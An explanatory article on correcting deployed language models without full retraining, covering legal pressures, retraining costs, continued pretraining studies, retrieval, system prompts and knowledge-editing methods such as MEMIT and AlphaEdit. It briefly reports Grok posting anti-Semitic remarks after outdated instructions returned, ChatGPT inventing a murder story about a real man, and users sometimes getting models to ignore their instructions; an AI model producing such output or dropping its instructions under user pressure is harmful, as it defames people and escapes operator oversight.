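# Updating deployed language models without retraining: facts, running costs, harmful output, and how the updates interact

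## Why a deployed language model needs changing

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models. A developer trains a model at great expense, releases it, and keeps it in service. Over time, facts go out of date, users find errors, courts and regulators make demands, and operators want to run the model on cheaper hardware. Training a new model for each need would cost too much, so developers make small changes to the existing one. A model that stays in service long enough accumulates several changes, and a later change can damage an earlier one.

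### Basic terms

A model's *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine its output. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, describes a typical model as a network of connected nodes, with a weight on each connection that training adjusts. Such a model usually contains no separate records that an engineer could look up and correct. Whatever it can recite about Paris or a pop song comes from statistical relationships among many weights, which is why changing a single fact is a research problem.

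*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word. *Post-training* is what the developer does afterwards to turn that predictor into a usable assistant, such as training it on examples of good conversations. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, and companies that download a model often fine-tune it again for their own purposes.

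*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a layer whose weights form a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with W + BA. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

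The EDPB's definition of *deployment* covers every stage of a model's use, including any operations after development, so correcting a live model is part of deployment even if it involves more training. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which the training text ends. The weights contain no information about later events, but a user or a search tool can supply newer text with the question.

### Needs that arise after release

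Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, list reasons to change a released model: false and harmful output, new regulation, tighter limits on computing resources, outdated knowledge, and the discovery of copyrighted material in the training data. These reasons fall into three groups: factuality, social responsibility and efficiency.

Factuality covers answers that have become wrong and answers that were never right. The AFP story *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (Digital Journal, 31 August 2026) gives a recent example of the first kind. If a user asks a model whose training text ends in July 2026 which chatbots fall under those rules, it will probably answer "none", which was correct when the training text ended.

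When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it gave an answer that had never been true. The reply described a man who had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year sentence, but it correctly gave the number and gender of Holmen's children and the name of his home town. The privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. The complaint, described in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), asks the authority to order OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. It relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The article requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, but it does not specify how to correct a language model.

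OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT to which it had since added online search. noyb accepts that search stopped ChatGPT from repeating the murder story, but argues that the false data may remain inside the model and that nobody can be sure of erasing it completely without retraining. noyb had met a similar difficulty in April 2024, in a complaint about a public figure's date of birth. By its account, OpenAI said it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it. The two sides disagree about whether a correction means a right answer on the screen or a change in the weights. The complaint has since moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. Even with search, AI systems can give false answers. MediaPost's *Google Challenges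 Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and that Google is contesting the ruling.

Social responsibility covers toxic or biased output and material that the model should not contain. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted anti-Semitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the company's explanation that a code change at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July brought outdated instructions back into use and stayed live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the system prompt (the standing instructions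 that an operator places before every conversation), not the underlying language model. If that is right, the problem could be fixed without changing the model's weights, and xAI says it removed the old code and reworked the system around it. Toxic behavior that a model has learned from its training text is harder to remove. The Grok episode also shows that an update can damage a property nobody meant to change.

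Demands to remove text have reached the courts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for music authors, against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", had made ChatGPT output the lyrics, and the court concluded that the model itself contained a reproduction of them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Filtering the lyrics from the outputs would therefore meet only part of the order. A law firm's case tracker lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court Munich (*GEMA v. OpenAI*), and the German music site laut.de still described the judgment as under appeal on 31 July 2026 (*KI-Urteil*, 2026).

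The Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case, Like Company against Google, in which they expected the EU's highest court to settle how copyright applies to training. The court may not do so. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, adds that a chatbot's real-time retrieval and reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. An operator who leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the model with new articles therefore takes on a different legal risk.

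The EDPB holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that others may be able to extract it. However, it lists techniques for removing or suppressing this data after training among the deployment-phase measures that go beyond what the law requires. It adds that, depending on the circumstances, a specific GDPR obligation may make some of its listed measures compulsory. Regulators must therefore judge case by case, and there is no general duty to remove personal data from the weights.

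A deployed model may need to run more efficiently even when nothing is wrong with it. Meta released Llama-3 8B in 2024 as an open model, which means anyone can download and alter its weights. Its eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits each. At 4 bits each they need about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone or a modest graphics card with 8 gigabytes. Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe a user who repairs a factual error in a model and later has to shrink it for mobile devices.

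### What counts as an intervention

An *intervention* is a change to one targeted property of a model, made after its main training, that should leave its other properties as they were. Examples include a short fine-tuning run that corrects a handful of answers, and compression, which targets the model's size or speed. Training a new model from scratch is not an intervention, because it replaces every property at once.

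The hard part of the definition is "everything else". *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), which deals with interventions on knowledge, gives each request a scope. A good update changes only the answers inside its scope. For a request about the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the scope includes other ways of asking about European capitals and excludes a question about the president of the United States.

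Researchers often call a change to a deployed model a *test-time intervention*. "Test time" is the period after training, when a model processes new inputs. The term describes when the change is made, and the change may be permanent. Once an engineer has edited or compressed the weights, every later user gets the altered model. Other changes are reversible, such as adjusting the *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it processes a prompt. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends this approach where a lasting rewrite of the weights is undesirable. An operator can restore the original model by switching the adjustment off.

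Extra reasoning at answer time, which has the confusingly similar name of test-time compute, is a separate matter. The model generates a long stretch of intermediate text before its reply, which takes more computing per question and often improves the answer. The weights stay the same, so a model with an outdated fact in its weights can still reason at length from that fact. The term "post-training" can cause the same confusion. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2026) in *AI Safety*, uses it both for refining models for specific tasks and for letting them use more computing.

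### A running case

Suppose a company runs a customer assistant on an open model with 8 billion parameters. Users have reported wrong or outdated answers to 50 questions. A safety review has found that the model contains hazardous knowledge about biology and computer attacks. The company also wants to move the service to cheaper graphics cards, which means storing each weight in 4 bits. This example is based on experiments by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, who applied batches of 50 edits to Llama-3 8B, tested it for hazardous knowledge and compressed it to 4 bits.

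*MMLU* (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that covers 57 subjects, from law to physics. Researchers use it as a rough measure of general ability. The strongest models have little room left to improve on it, but a small model's score still drops when the model is damaged. *WMDP* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Kolbeinsson and colleagues use its 3,260 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

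Both tests offer four choices per question, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Because of this *chance level*, raw scores overstate what a model knows. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a model that scores 60% knows about 47% of the answers. A score near 25% on MMLU means that an update has ruined the model, but on WMDP it is the goal of unlearning. Luck alone moves a guesser's score on 3,260 questions by about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the difference between 25% and 26% is not meaningful. A score far below chance would be suspicious, since a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if it can still identify them.

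| Job | Test | Result the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 50 facts | The 50 questions, along with rewordings of them | The new answer each time |
| Remove hazardous knowledge | WMDP | About 25% |
| Store each weight in 4 bits | MMLU before and after | Little or no drop |

Suppose an engineer tries each job on a fresh copy of the model and all three succeed. The company still knows very little about the model it plans to serve, which must carry all three changes in the same eight billion weights. Compression to 4 bits alters nearly every weight, including those that the edits and the unlearning have just adjusted, and rounding can cancel a small adjustment. Compressing first does not remove the problem, because an editing method calculates its changes from the current weights, which rounding has already altered. The three jobs can be done in six different orders, and testing each job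 separately does not show which order is best.

A good MMLU score on the final model would not prove that the earlier updates still work, either. MMLU does not test the 50 corrections, so all of them could revert without changing the score. Hazardous knowledge could also return unnoticed, and if it affected any biology or computer science answers, it would probably raise the score. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call interventions *composable* when each leaves the success of earlier and later ones intact, and in their experiments compression often failed that standard. The company therefore has to test the compressed model itself on the 50 questions and WMDP, and repeat both tests whenever it changes the weights again.

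## Full retraining compared with lighter ways to update

The company with the customer assistant could in principle solve all three of its problems by training a new model on corrected text. Few companies can afford that, and a developer who can will not do it for 50 wrong answers. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Upwork, which deploys such models, points out that a full pass over the accumulated data costs more at every update because the data keep growing.

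There are four lighter alternatives to full retraining. *Continued pretraining* resumes the original next-word training on newer text. *Retrieval* leaves the weights unchanged and supplies documents or search results along with each question. An operator can also rewrite the system prompt, or change the weights for one narrow purpose, such as editing facts, removing knowledge or compressing the model.

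| Method | What changes | Cost and delay | What it can fix | What it cannot fix | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Every weight, and the model's design if the developer wishes | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars; months | Anything that stems from the training text or the design | Events after the new cutoff | Return to the old model |
| Continued pretraining | Potentially every weight | Roughly $350–1,600 per run for an 8-billion-parameter model; days, plus new post-training | A general drift out of date | Unwanted knowledge; single facts, unless the text repeats them often | Restore the saved weights, or detach the LoRA matrices |
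| Retrieval | The text that accompanies each question | Extra computing on every question; minutes, once a search system exists | Missing or outdated facts, if the search finds the right page | Knowledge and habits in the weights | Delete or replace the document |
| New system prompt | The standing instructions | Almost nothing; minutes | Tone, refusals, a handful of facts | Knowledge and habits in the weights | Restore the old text |
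| Targeted weight change | Selected weights, or nearly all of them in compression | Usually minutes to hours on a few graphics cards | Chosen facts, hazardous material, memory use | A general drift out of date | Restore a saved copy, then redo any later changes |

### What a new model costs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, its 2025 model. Epoch multiplied 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chip by a rental price of about $2 an hour. It inferred the number of hours from xAI's public statements about an earlier model and an assumption about how far xAI scaled up. A second calculation, from the purchase price of the hardware and the cost of electricity, gives the same total. Both calculations use the same chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't show that the number of hours is right, and Epoch calls xAI's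 statements vague.

On 100,000 chips, the 246 million chip-hours would take a little over three months of uninterrupted running, before any post-training or safety testing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. The computing used in the largest language-model runs has grown faster, at five times a year since 2020.

Final training runs account for only part of a developer's spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of released models. Final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, also Chinese. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.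 A developer who repeats a known recipe on newer text can skip much of this work, so a plain refresh costs closer to the price of the final run. Staff costs are additional, and an older Epoch AI study estimated that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model.

Whether this is too expensive depends on who is paying. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a training run as expensive as Grok 4's would have used about a twentieth of that. A leading developer can therefore afford to retrain from time to time, but not whenever a user reports a wrong answer. Most companies that download an open model cannot retrain it at all.

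### What an update costs

Developers measure training text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A standard approximation for the computing that a training run needs is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For each token, the model spends about two operations per weight on its prediction, and the training program spends about four more on working out how to adjust that weight.

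Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in the running case, on about 15 trillion tokens. The model has 8.03 billion weights, so training took about 6 × 8.03 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 7.2 × 10²³. Continued pretraining on 6 billion tokens of newer text needs about 6 × 8.03 billion × 6 billion operations, or 2.9 × 10²⁰. The update takes 1/2,500 of the original computing because the model is the same size and trains on 1/2,500 as many tokens.

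Denain and Wu estimate cost by dividing the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. They assume a chip that peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, runs at 15–35% of that peak, and rents for $1.50–3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, the update takes roughly 230 to 540 chip-hours and costs between $350 and $1,600. A server with eight chips would finish it in one to three days. By the same method, the estimated cost of the original run is $0.9–4 million, far below that of Grok 4, because Llama-3.1-8B is a small model.

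These sums cover one successful run. They leave out trial runs to find good settings and, if the developer starts from the raw pretrained model, a new round of post-training.

### What continued pretraining achieves

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, September 2026) tested this kind of update on six open models with between 1 and 8 billion weights: three from Meta's Llama family, two from OLMo2 and one from Google's Gemma. The researchers trained each model further on educational web pages crawled after its knowledge cutoff. The main version of this dataset held 6 billion tokens. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. The rest were known pages crawled again, some of them unchanged, so each model saw a good deal of old material again.

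The test was Daily Oracle, a collection of true/false and multiple-choice questions that a program generates from daily news. Öncel and colleagues split the questions at each model's cutoff. Their main measure is *Macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. For each possible answer, such as "true", it combines the share of the model's "true" answers that are correct with the share of questions whose correct answer is "true" that the model gets right. It then averages the results over all possible answers. This penalizes a model for favoring one answer. If half the statements in a set are true and half are false, a model that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 50% but a Macro-F1 of only 0.33.

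Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.043. OLMo2-7B gained the most, at 0.09, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.02 and Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.01. Scores on older questions also rose, by 0.027 on average. Both average gains are statistically significant by a conventional test, although six models is a small sample. When the researchers retrained two of the models, the scores changed by up to 0.015, so the smaller individual gains could be noise. They also tried several training settings and reported the best run for each model, which somewhat inflates the results.

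The reason the models differ so much is unclear. Öncel and colleagues suspect that a model already trained on a lot of text for its size has less capacity to learn more. OLMo2-7B had been trained on about 555 tokens per weight, and Llama-3.2-1B, the one model that got worse, on about 7,260. However, Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the pattern, and the correlation across six models is not statistically significant. If they are right, this is a problem for the company in the running case, because such companies prefer small, heavily trained models.

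Every model's average score across thirteen standard tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its starting value, but scores on some individual tests changed more. OLMo2-7B fell from 64% to 58% on a test of common sense and from 92% to 88% on basic arithmetic. Gains on other tests, including five points on a reading test, offset these losses in its average.

### Forgetting behind a rising average

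A model's average score can rise even as it loses answers it used to get right, so Öncel and colleagues compared the answers one by one. After continued pretraining, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% of all the true/false questions about events before the cutoff, and from right to wrong on 9.3%. With 13,442 questions, that is about 3,500 answers gained and 1,250 lost. The claim that continued pretraining causes no catastrophic forgetting therefore holds only for the net change in accuracy.

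Some of these changes between right and wrong answers are due to chance. On a true/false question, a model that does not know the answer can switch from right to wrong without having lost any knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are less likely, the same model gained 7.8% and lost 5.7%. The exact size of the true/false gain is also uncertain. The paper's accuracy table shows OLMo2-7B rising 7 points on those older questions, from 62% to 69%, but the answer-by-answer count implies a gain of 16.7 points.

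Across 191 pairs of measurements from different models and settings, each additional answer gained came with about 0.6 answers lost. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses. This is probably because a network stores many facts in overlapping sets of weights, and ordinary training does not identify which adjustments will disturb a fact that somebody still needs. The trade may be acceptable for a general assistant, but if a company has promised a customer a particular correction, it matters which answers are lost.

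### How much of the gain is new knowledge

A model can score higher on questions about recent news without having learned the news itself. Only about 1% of the Daily Oracle questions came from articles in the training text. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions about pages published after their last training crawl, so no training page could have reported the events. Five of the six models improved on these questions too. The average gain across all six was 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the ordinary recent questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the models gained better-aligned knowledge and reasoning about the present rather than memorizing pages.

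Much of the gain may instead come from better guessing about current affairs in general. Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. It updated Llama-3.2-3B three times, with text from the first half of 2024, then the second half, then the first half of 2025. The first round raised the model's score on questions about early 2025 from 0.507 to 0.566, and after all three rounds the score was 0.589. More than 70% of the improvement therefore came before the model was trained on any text from 2025. The study is good evidence that a light update does little general harm, but weaker evidence that it teaches particular facts.

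Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, directly measured how well a model learned particular facts. They used 128 Japanese entertainment articles published after the model's training cutoff. A second language model wrote 200 paraphrases of each article, along with 50 questions and answers. They then trained the target model with LoRA, first on the paraphrases, then on the questions and answers, and finally on pairs contrasting the correct answer with the model's own reply. They repeated this cycle seven times. Accuracy on newly written questions about the articles rose from 2% to as much as 82%. Each test used only 100 questions, so chance could shift a score by about eight points either way, but the gain is far larger than that. Training on questions and answers alone reached no more than 19% in the first five rounds.

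The result shows that a model can absorb specific news through its weights when the training data repeats it many times. Each round used 25,600 paraphrases for 128 short articles. A model is unlikely to learn a fact that appears once in a web crawl as well. To correct 50 wrong answers, a company needs either this kind of repetition or an editing method that writes facts into the weights more directly.

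### Whether the gains last

An update to a pretrained model has to persist through the post-training that follows. Öncel and colleagues put updated and original versions of two models through identical post-training. They began with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model on example conversations, and then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

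The updated OLMo2-7B kept its advantage after SFT, answering 57% of the recent true/false questions correctly, against 52% for the original, and DPO raised its score to 59%. The original's Macro-F1 on those questions was only 0.37, close to the score of a model that gives the same answer every time. Part of the updated model's lead may come from no longer giving the same answer to almost every question.

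The results for Llama-3.1-8B were mixed. After SFT, the three updated versions scored 0.38–0.47 on recent multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.37 for the original, but only 0.43–0.51 on recent true/false questions, compared with 0.52. DPO then changed the scores by at most 0.02, mostly downwards. The researchers conclude that the gains carry over robustly through SFT, but this conclusion fits the results for OLMo2-7B much better than those for Llama-3.1-8B.

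Öncel and colleagues updated the pretrained models before post-training and recommend that others do the same. To follow this recommendation, a company that has only used the chat version would have to go back to the pretrained model, update it and carry out its own post-training. Continuing to pretrain the chat version directly would be quicker, but their experiments give no evidence about how that affects its conversational style or its refusals.

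Over three successive updates, Llama-3.2-3B kept most of its gain from the first. Its score on questions from early 2024 rose from 0.482 to 0.506 after the update covering that period, and was 0.503 after two more. The final model also did about as well as one trained on all the text in a single run. Öncel and colleagues attribute this stability to the overlap between crawls, which means the model trains on old material again in every round. A hand-made correction isn't repeated in this way, so if the old answer is still all over the web, a new crawl could teach it to the model again.

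LoRA makes this kind of update easier to withdraw, because an operator can remove the matrices it adds and restore the old model. With large enough matrices, LoRA matched full continued pretraining on the news questions for both models it was tried on, and it saved memory but not time.

### Documents and instructions at answer time

A specific fact is often easier to supply to the model as text than to train into it. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the operator splits its documents into passages and indexes them. A search program then finds the passages that best match each question and adds them to the prompt. A corrected page takes effect as soon as it is indexed, and deleting the page withdraws the correction.

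Retrieval adds computing to every question. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on it takes. If each question brings 2,000 extra tokens of documents, the extra reading for 9 million questions takes as much computing as the whole 6-billion-token update. Retrieval therefore takes much less computing than continued pretraining for a small service, but may not for a very busy one. However, continued pretraining does not provide the same reliable access to a given page.

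Retrieval also depends on finding the right page and on the model using it. Dai, Teehan and Ren, who created Daily Oracle, found that models' accuracy fell from 2020 to 2024 and fell faster after their knowledge cutoffs. According to Öncel and colleagues, that decline persisted even when the models could retrieve articles. Retrieved documents can add facts to an answer, but they don't change the weights, so they cannot remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. If the model is open, anyone can also run it without the search system.

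Changing the system prompt is even quicker, because the change applies from the next conversation. This suits rules of conduct, such as a topic to avoid or a tone to adopt, and can supply a few facts, such as a changed phone number. It is also the natural first response in an emergency. In April 2025, OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions before withdrawing a faulty update. Faulty instructions take effect just as quickly as a repair, as xAI's outdated instructions for Grok did.

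A prompt does not scale well to hundreds of corrections. Each correction lengthens the text the model must read, instructions can conflict, and the model may fail to follow them. A determined user can sometimes get the model to ignore them. Developers have tried to make such instructions stronger by training a prefix of numbers in place of written words, but this also leaves the model's weights unchanged.

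### Whether light updates can replace retraining

Retraining allows changes that none of these methods can make. A developer can leave song lyrics or weapons-related biology out of the training text, choose a different mix of sources, or redesign the network. This difference is the basis for noyb's doubt that anyone can be sure of erasing false data without retraining. A model that was never trained on a text has no knowledge of it to suppress, but that certainty depends on the filter, which can miss a lyric quoted in a review.

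A new model also starts without earlier patches. A developer who includes all the corrections in the training text doesn't have to worry about one update damaging another, at least until the released model needs changing again.

However, a new model changes everything at once, including what worked. The developer has to repeat every test, and an old error will return if the text that caused it is still in the training data. A bigger training run also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not rate it much higher than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

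OpenAI has returned to larger new training runs, after a period when it looked as if leading developers might rely less on them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but it expected the next flagship to reverse this. Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest training-compute estimate in Epoch's database, at about 940 septillion operations. That is some 1,300 times the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the Astra run the company's first on more than 100,000 graphics chips, in an interview cited in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists pretraining among the areas of work behind the model.

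Light updates, then, keep a leading model usable while its successor is in training, but no developer of such a model has shown that these updates can replace the successor. The strongest evidence that light updates can keep a model usable for longer comes from one small model, tested over three updates of the same kind and 18 months of web text.

A company that depends on someone else's open model cannot order a retraining, so it keeps its updates until it can download a better model. It can then reuse its documents and most of its system prompt, but an engineer has to make the 50 corrections again, because an editing method calculates weight changes for one particular set of weights.

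## Editing facts in the weights

*Knowledge editing* changes a model's answers to specific factual questions and should leave its other answers unchanged. Ordinary training has to repeat a fact many times, but an editing program needs only one short statement per fact because it directly calculates a change to a few weight matrices. It could apply the company's 50 corrections to a copy of the model within minutes.

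Many current editing methods build on MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). MEMIT treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport" and "basketball". An edit replaces the object. If it works, the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball".

### Where MEMIT makes the change

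A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3 8B). In each layer, an *attention* part collects information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward* part then processes each token on its own. Both add their results to the token's *hidden state*, a list of numbers carried from layer to layer.

Researchers use *causal tracing* to find the layers that supply a fact. They scramble the subject's name inside the network so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore one hidden state at a time. If restoring a state brings the answer back, that state carries the fact. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to the last token of the subject ("Jordan" in this case) and to the feed-forward parts of layers 3 to 8. In Llama-3 8B, editors usually change layers 4 to 8.

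MEMIT edits W, the weight matrix in the second of a feed-forward part's two main stages. The list of numbers that enters W is the *key*, and the list that comes out is the *value*. The key identifies the subject, and the value adds the model's stored information about it. In Llama-3 8B, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096, so W contains about 59 million weights. Five such matrices make up less than 4% of the model.

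The weight matrix W works like a store that maps keys to values, but it has no separate slot for each fact. Every key is multiplied by the same weights, so changing them for one key also changes the values returned for similar keys.

### Calculating the change

For each correction, MEMIT first searches for a hidden state that would produce the new answer. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the hidden state at the subject's last token in small steps that make the new answer more probable. It also puts random text in front of the prompt so that the new state works in more than one context. MEMIT then uses the difference between the new state and the original one to calculate how much the values have to change.

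MEMIT then calculates Δ, the change to W:

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

- K contains the keys of the facts to correct, one column per fact.
- R contains the gaps, again one column per fact. Each gap is the wanted value minus the value that W currently gives.
- C summarizes the keys to protect.
- The ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the ⁻¹ stands for the inverse.

The formula is a compromise between two aims. Let K₀ contain the keys of everything the model already knows. MEMIT chooses the Δ that minimizes

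‖ΔK − R‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how far the corrections fall short, and the second how much the change disturbs existing knowledge. At the minimum, Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, which gives the formula above with C = K₀K₀ᵀ.

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model has learned, so MEMIT runs ordinary text through the model, averages kkᵀ over the keys k that appear, and multiplies the average by a number λ to get C. A larger λ protects old knowledge better but weakens the corrections. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used 100,000 text samples and set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

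MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers to keep the change to each one small. In GPT-J, it starts with the gap between the current hidden state and one that would produce the new fact. It tries to close a sixth of that gap in layer 3, recalculates the hidden states, tries to close a fifth of the remaining gap in layer 4, and continues until layer 8, where it tries to close the rest. In the same 2024 study, 10,000 edits took about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on LLaMA, which ran at lower numerical precision. At those rates, 50 edits take one to three minutes.

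### An example in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The fact to correct has the key (1, 0). W currently maps this key to (3, 1), and the wanted value is (1, 2), so R is (−2, 1). Let C = I/9, where I is the identity matrix. C then has 1/9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it protects all directions equally.

K Kᵀ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. C + K Kᵀ therefore has 10/9 and 1/9 on its diagonal, and its inverse has 0.9 and 9 there. Multiplying Kᵀ by that inverse gives (0.9, 0), so Δ maps any key (a, b) to 0.9 × a × R.

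| Key | What the edit adds to its value | Share of the full correction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (−1.8, 0.9) | 90% |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 0) | 0% |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly similar | (−1.08, 0.54) | 54% |

The edited fact now has the value (1.2, 1.9), most of the way to the target of (1, 2). It falls short because C penalizes any change. With C = I/99, the edit would make 99% of the intended change. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this tolerance for inexact edits as the main difference between MEMIT and its predecessor ROME, which requires an exact match for each new fact. MEMIT's looser objective lets it solve for many facts at once.

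The model gives the new answer whenever the shift in the value makes that answer more probable than the alternatives, and a partial shift is often enough. Moving a value 90% of the way therefore doesn't mean that the model gives the right answer 90% of the time.

### Success, generalization and locality

Researchers judge an edit by three measures. *Success* is the share of corrections the model gives when prompted with the wording used for the edit. *Generalization* is the share it gives when the prompt is reworded. *Locality* measures whether answers outside the edit's scope stay the same. In the example, (1, 0) tests success, and a reworded question would ideally produce a key close to it. If (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) belong to unrelated facts, the edit damages the fact at (0.6, 0.8) but not the one at (0, 1).

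Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, compared keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for keys that point the same way and 0 for keys at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the keys for one fact phrased as a statement, a question and an instruction had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.92, while keys for different subjects had a similarity of about 0.04. An edit therefore tends to carry over to new wordings of a fact and leave facts about other subjects unchanged.

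Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT by writing 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J as one batch. Success was 96.7% and generalization 89.7%. Locality, the share of unrelated questions answered correctly, was 26.6%, close to the unedited model's 27.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reached 69.6% success. ROME, which can only insert facts one at a time, reached 21.0% success and left the model able to answer only 0.9% of the unrelated questions.

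These tests can miss damage to other facts about the same subject. Their locality questions cover other subjects or randomly chosen facts, whose keys differ from the edited fact's key. Other facts about Michael Jordan have almost the same key as the edited fact, because the model often computes the key before it processes the relation in the question.

Several corrections to one subject cause a related problem. If a company changes both the price and the warranty period of one product, MEMIT receives two different wanted values for almost the same key. The extension MEMIT-Merge looks for a single value that satisfies both. Liu, Si and colleagues found that such edits work when the prompt repeats the edited statement but often fail when a user phrases the request as an instruction. In their measurements on 200 samples, a joint value tolerated a disturbance of about 23 units before the answer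 failed, compared with 93 for a single edit. Rewording the prompt caused a disturbance of about 26. Part of this disturbance comes from C, whose inverse magnifies small differences between keys in directions that are rare in ordinary text. Replacing C with the identity matrix cut the disturbance to about 17. Customers mostly ask questions and give instructions, so the company should test its 50 corrections in those forms.

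### Protecting other knowledge with AlphaEdit

MEMIT trades new facts off against old ones. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), tries to avoid the trade by changing W only in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. These directions form the *null space* of the protected keys. A matrix P, the *projection*, removes every other component from the change, so that ΔP K₀ = 0 and each protected key keeps its old value. AlphaEdit then fits the new facts with what remains:

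Δ = R Kᵀ P (Kₚ Kₚᵀ P + K Kᵀ P + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, so the formula also discourages changes that would undo them. The I keeps the change small.

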